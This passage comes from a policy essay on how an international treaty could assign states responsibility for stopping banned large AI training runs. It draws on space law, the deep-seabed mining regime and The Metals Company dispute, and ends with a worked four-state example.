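> A State Party shall not allow anyone to send the weights of a large model abroad without a record of the computation used to train it. The sending state shall remain responsible for the copies that stay, and the receiving state for those that arrive. Computation used for further training shall count towards the same limit.

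The record would catch a company that trains one model at four sites in turn, using 4 × 10²³ FLOP at each. When the file reached the third site, the record would show 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the host could work out the new total:

(8 × 10²³) + (4 × 10²³) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the weights arrived without a record, perhaps because the earlier sites were outside the treaty, the third host would have to refuse any further training large enough to need approval. This would burden honest developers who build on published models, many of which have no reliable record.

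The rule for weights would still be much weaker than the one for chips. A model with 500 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection that carries 10¹⁰ bits a second could send it abroad in about 13 minutes. Customs officers will not see it leave, so governments would have to rely on the data center's own security. Once a company has published the weights, nobody can say how many copies there are or which states have them.

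### Should one state be responsible, or several?

If a treaty included all these clauses, four or five states could be responsible for the same run. That leaves fewer gaps, because a company would have to escape all the clauses. But the states might give conflicting orders. State C might tell the operator to keep the machines on so that inspectors can copy the records, while State D tells it to switch them off. Each government might also assume that another was dealing with the problem until it was too late.

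Making a single state responsible avoids both problems, but it lets companies choose which state that is. If only the state of incorporation were responsible, a company could register a new subsidiary wherever the regulator was weakest. If only the state hosting the chips were responsible, the company could rent chips in another country.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 seems to assign oversight to a single state. Article VI, which Dahlitz quotes, requires private activities in space to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". An AI treaty should likewise require a company to get a government's permission before it starts, and require the government to keep supervising it afterwards.

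But the treaty does not define "appropriate". If a company from State A launches a satellite from State C, either state could claim to be the appropriate one, and either could say that the other is. A 1972 convention on damage by space objects is clearer. It makes a state liable when the launch is from its territory or facility, so a state can be liable for a foreign company's launch.

Dahlitz also explains that states could accept such broad duties in space because no other state's interests conflict with theirs there. Data centers are always on some state's territory, so an AI treaty that relied on the word "appropriate" to settle the choice would risk the dispute it was meant to prevent.

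### How the law of the sea assigns mining companies

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea has a more precise system. A private company that wants to mine the deep seabed outside national waters needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals have "effective control" of the company, that state must sponsor it too.

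The leading explanation of this system is the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's 2011 advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*. The judges noted that no state has to sponsor anyone. Nationality and control are not enough to make a company obey the treaty, so the system also requires a government to agree to sponsor the company. A government that doubts it can supervise a company can refuse.

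A sponsor must "ensure" that the company follows the rules, and the judges read this as a duty of due diligence, not a guarantee. They added that the standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as knowledge improves. The sponsor's laws must be in force for as long as the contract is. If negotiators of an AI treaty want strict liability, they will need to say so explicitly, because "ensure" probably won't achieve it.

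The judges also warned against sponsors "of convenience", which companies choose for their leniency, and held that the general duties of sponsors are the same for rich and poor states. If a company has two sponsors and both fail in their duties, each is normally liable for all the resulting damage. But if the sponsors met their duties and the company cannot pay for all the damage, nobody has to cover the rest. The judges suggested a trust fund for such cases.

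Joint liability is useful for paying compensation but does less to stop a training run, because it doesn't settle which government should call the data center. "Effective control" has also been hard to define. The International Seabed Authority's staff wrote about the question in 2016, and the Authority's *Effective Control Discussion Paper 2023* (2023) was still examining it.

#### The Metals Company

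A current dispute shows how a company can get around this system. The Metals Company is headquartered in Vancouver. Its subsidiary Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) has held an exploration contract with the Authority since July 2011, and another subsidiary has one through Tonga. Nauru sponsors NORI, which was formed there, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). If owning a company amounted to effective control, Canada would presumably have to sponsor NORI too, but the tribunal's account mentions only Nauru.

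In April 2025, a third subsidiary, TMC USA, applied to the United States for a permit to mine in international waters. The United States has not joined the convention and has its own seabed mining law. Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reports that observers saw the application as an attempt to sidestep the Authority, which had not finished its mining rules. TMC USA has since applied for a larger area, about 65,000 square kilometres, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance*.

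The Authority could not regulate TMC USA directly, so it turned to the companies it had contracts with. It began an inquiry into possible breaches, and in March 2026 it told NORI that NORI was one of the companies under scrutiny. Greenpeace (2026) argued that the Authority had a duty to find out how far the Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries were involved in the American application.

NORI sued the Authority in June. Its case and a parallel one by the Tongan subsidiary were the first contentious proceedings before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On 18 July, the judges ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions. They did not suspend the inquiry (Hong, *Before Exploitation Begins*, 2026). The Authority later extended the disputed exploration contract, Eco-Business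 reported in *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

The American application has also moved forward. Conservation groups sued in September over its certification, alleging that the government had not published the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). The company expects a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

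Canada's position is the most instructive part of the dispute for an AI treaty. Greenpeace's *Claiming the Commons* (2026) discusses Canada's obligations under the convention and who is responsible for the company's actions. Article 139, the convention's main clause about companies, makes states responsible for seabed mining by companies that they or their nationals effectively control. Read literally, this could oblige Canada to make TMC USA follow the convention. But the 2011 opinion treats Article 139 as a rule for sponsoring states, on the assumption that a company can only mine if it has a sponsor. That assumption doesn't fit a company that never asks for one. On this reading, Article 139 does not cover TMC USA, though Canada may have other duties under the convention.

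An AI treaty should base each state's duties directly on its links to a company. It can also require a government's approval for each large training run, but the home state's duty must still apply if the company never seeks approval.

### A lead state with backups

Negotiators can get most of the benefits of both approaches by making every linked state responsible and putting one in charge:

> The State Party where the chips are shall lead the response to a suspected banned run. If the chips are in a state that is not a party, the lead shall pass to the State Party from which staff direct the run, then to the home state of a company that directs or hosts it, and then to the home state of that company's controlling parent. Any of these states may order the run to stop, and each shall do so if the lead state has not acted within two hours of a warning. Only the lead state may allow the run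 to resume.

If the chips are in several member states, the state with the most could lead. The last two sentences settle conflicts between governments by making an order to stop override any order to continue.

The obvious danger is that a government could use this power to disrupt a foreign competitor. International inspectors should therefore review each order within a day, and a government that had no reasonable grounds should pay for the lost computing time. If an hour on one chip costs $2, stopping 100,000 chips for a day would cost:

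100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million

That is enough to discourage frivolous orders without deterring a government that has real evidence. It would not compensate a company that lost an important customer because of the delay.

### Prosecuting people wherever they travel

The clauses on companies still leave out engineers whose own governments have no law against their work. The Harvard Sussex draft on biological and chemical weapons has a solution, which Meselson and Robinson (2004), in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, set out in full. An AI treaty could adapt the draft's duty to extradite or prosecute suspects:

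> A State Party that finds in its territory a person suspected of knowingly taking part in a banned training run shall extradite that person or submit the case to its prosecutors, whatever the person's nationality and wherever the run took place.

The Harvard Sussex draft covers people who order or knowingly assist the work as well as those who do it. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* gives the example of someone who sells expertise from a third country and could face extradition from any member state. The draft also applies to companies where national law allows them to be criminally liable. A state cannot extradite a company, so it would have to prosecute one it found on its territory.

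The idea has attracted some official interest. The Netherlands presented the draft to a European Union working group in January 2002, and Britain included the proposal in a consultation paper that April.

This clause would be harder to justify for AI. Meselson and Robinson compare biological and chemical weapons with piracy and hijacking, which almost every government condemns. Training a large model is legal nearly everywhere, and a government outside the treaty would object strongly if another state arrested its citizens for work that was lawful at home. The clause should at least keep two of the draft's safeguards. Suspects can argue that they reasonably believed their conduct was allowed, and a state can refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds to think the request is really motivated by the person's nationality or politics.

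Even with these safeguards, the threat of arrest only matters to people who want to travel.

### Would other governments accept the cost?

Many governments would see the parent clause as overreach, although unlike the American embargoes, it would enforce a ban that all the states concerned had accepted. Dahlitz argued that when a treaty serves the whole international community, each party should apply the treaty's rules in other parties' territory, even if they duplicate the host's own law. She also offered reciprocity as a rule of thumb, although it isn't a legal test. The United States, for example, would have to accept that China could order a Chinese parent to stop a banned run by its American subsidiary. A government that finds this intolerable should not ask for the same power. The treaty should also forbid states to use these powers for other purposes, such as trade policy.

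Host governments could still pass blocking laws, as Britain and France did over the pipeline. A short clause would deal with members:

> No State Party shall forbid or punish compliance with an order to stop a banned training run.

This adds very little to a member's burden, because it has already promised to prevent the run. A state outside the treaty could still block the order, and its courts could remove the subsidiary from the parent's control, as a French court did with Fruehauf France. The parent's home state would then have to rely on measures at home, such as cutting off the subsidiary's money, code and chips.

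Companies could also move to states outside the treaty, and The Metals Company's American application suggests that a powerful non-member may welcome them. The hand-over clauses would make moving harder, since a company would need permission to take its chips and weights, but its engineers could still leave with what they know.

The Security Council could bind non-members directly. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required all states to outlaw private work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But the *Commentary to the Draft Convention* points out that the resolution has no rules on jurisdiction or extradition, and any of the five permanent members could veto a similar resolution on AI.

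*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) argues that every state already has a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. It bases this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious risk. The paper acknowledges that the principle's exact legal scope is still disputed, and the 2011 seabed opinion found only a trend towards making it part of customary law. Even if the paper is right, a general duty to regulate would not set a limit on training or decide which state must stop a particular run. It would help put pressure on a government outside the treaty, but it is a poor substitute for the missing clause.

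Small hosts have a different complaint, because they would have the heaviest duties and often the fewest experts. Lower standards for them would attract exactly the companies that want weak supervision. The judges in the seabed case rejected that approach for sponsors' general duties, but added that developing states should receive help, including training. A fee on chips could pay for it. If 100,000 chips cost $30,000 each, an annual fee of 0.1 percent would raise:

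100,000 × $30,000 × 0.001 = $3 million

That would pay for 20 inspectors at $150,000 each. The owners would hardly notice the fee. A host with only one large data center could share the inspectors with its neighbours.

### The four-state run under the combined wording

In the running example, the parent is from State A, the subsidiary and its staff are in State B, the chips are in State C and the data center's owner is from State D. Suppose the run is above the limit and the parent's head office gives no help.

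If all four states have joined, State C leads and orders the operator to stop the job. State B can tell the subsidiary to cancel it, State D can give orders to the operator's head office and obtain its records, and State A can make the parent use its control over the subsidiary. Suppose the run uses 100,000 chips, which together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. Inspectors warn all four governments after one hour, and State C does nothing. The other three must act two hours later, when the run has used:

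(4 × 10¹⁹) × 10,800 seconds ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP

The run would then be at 43 percent of the limit, so there would still be time to stop it. With a million chips, the run would have passed the limit after about 42 minutes, before anyone sent the warning, so only approval in advance would work for data centers of that size.

The combined wording makes the most difference when some of the states have not joined:

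| States outside the treaty | Must stop the run under the chemical convention's wording | Leads under the combined wording | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | C and B | C | B, D and A |
| C | B | B | D and A |
| B and C | None | D | A |
| B, C and D | None | A | None |
| All four | None | None | None |

In the fourth row, the duty to stop the run depends on State A's power over the parent. If the parent sold the subsidiary to a buyer from a state outside the treaty, State A would lose its power over the subsidiary, and the result would be the same as in the last row. Members could then refuse to export more chips to the data center and could arrest the engineers if they travelled, but no state would have to stop the run.
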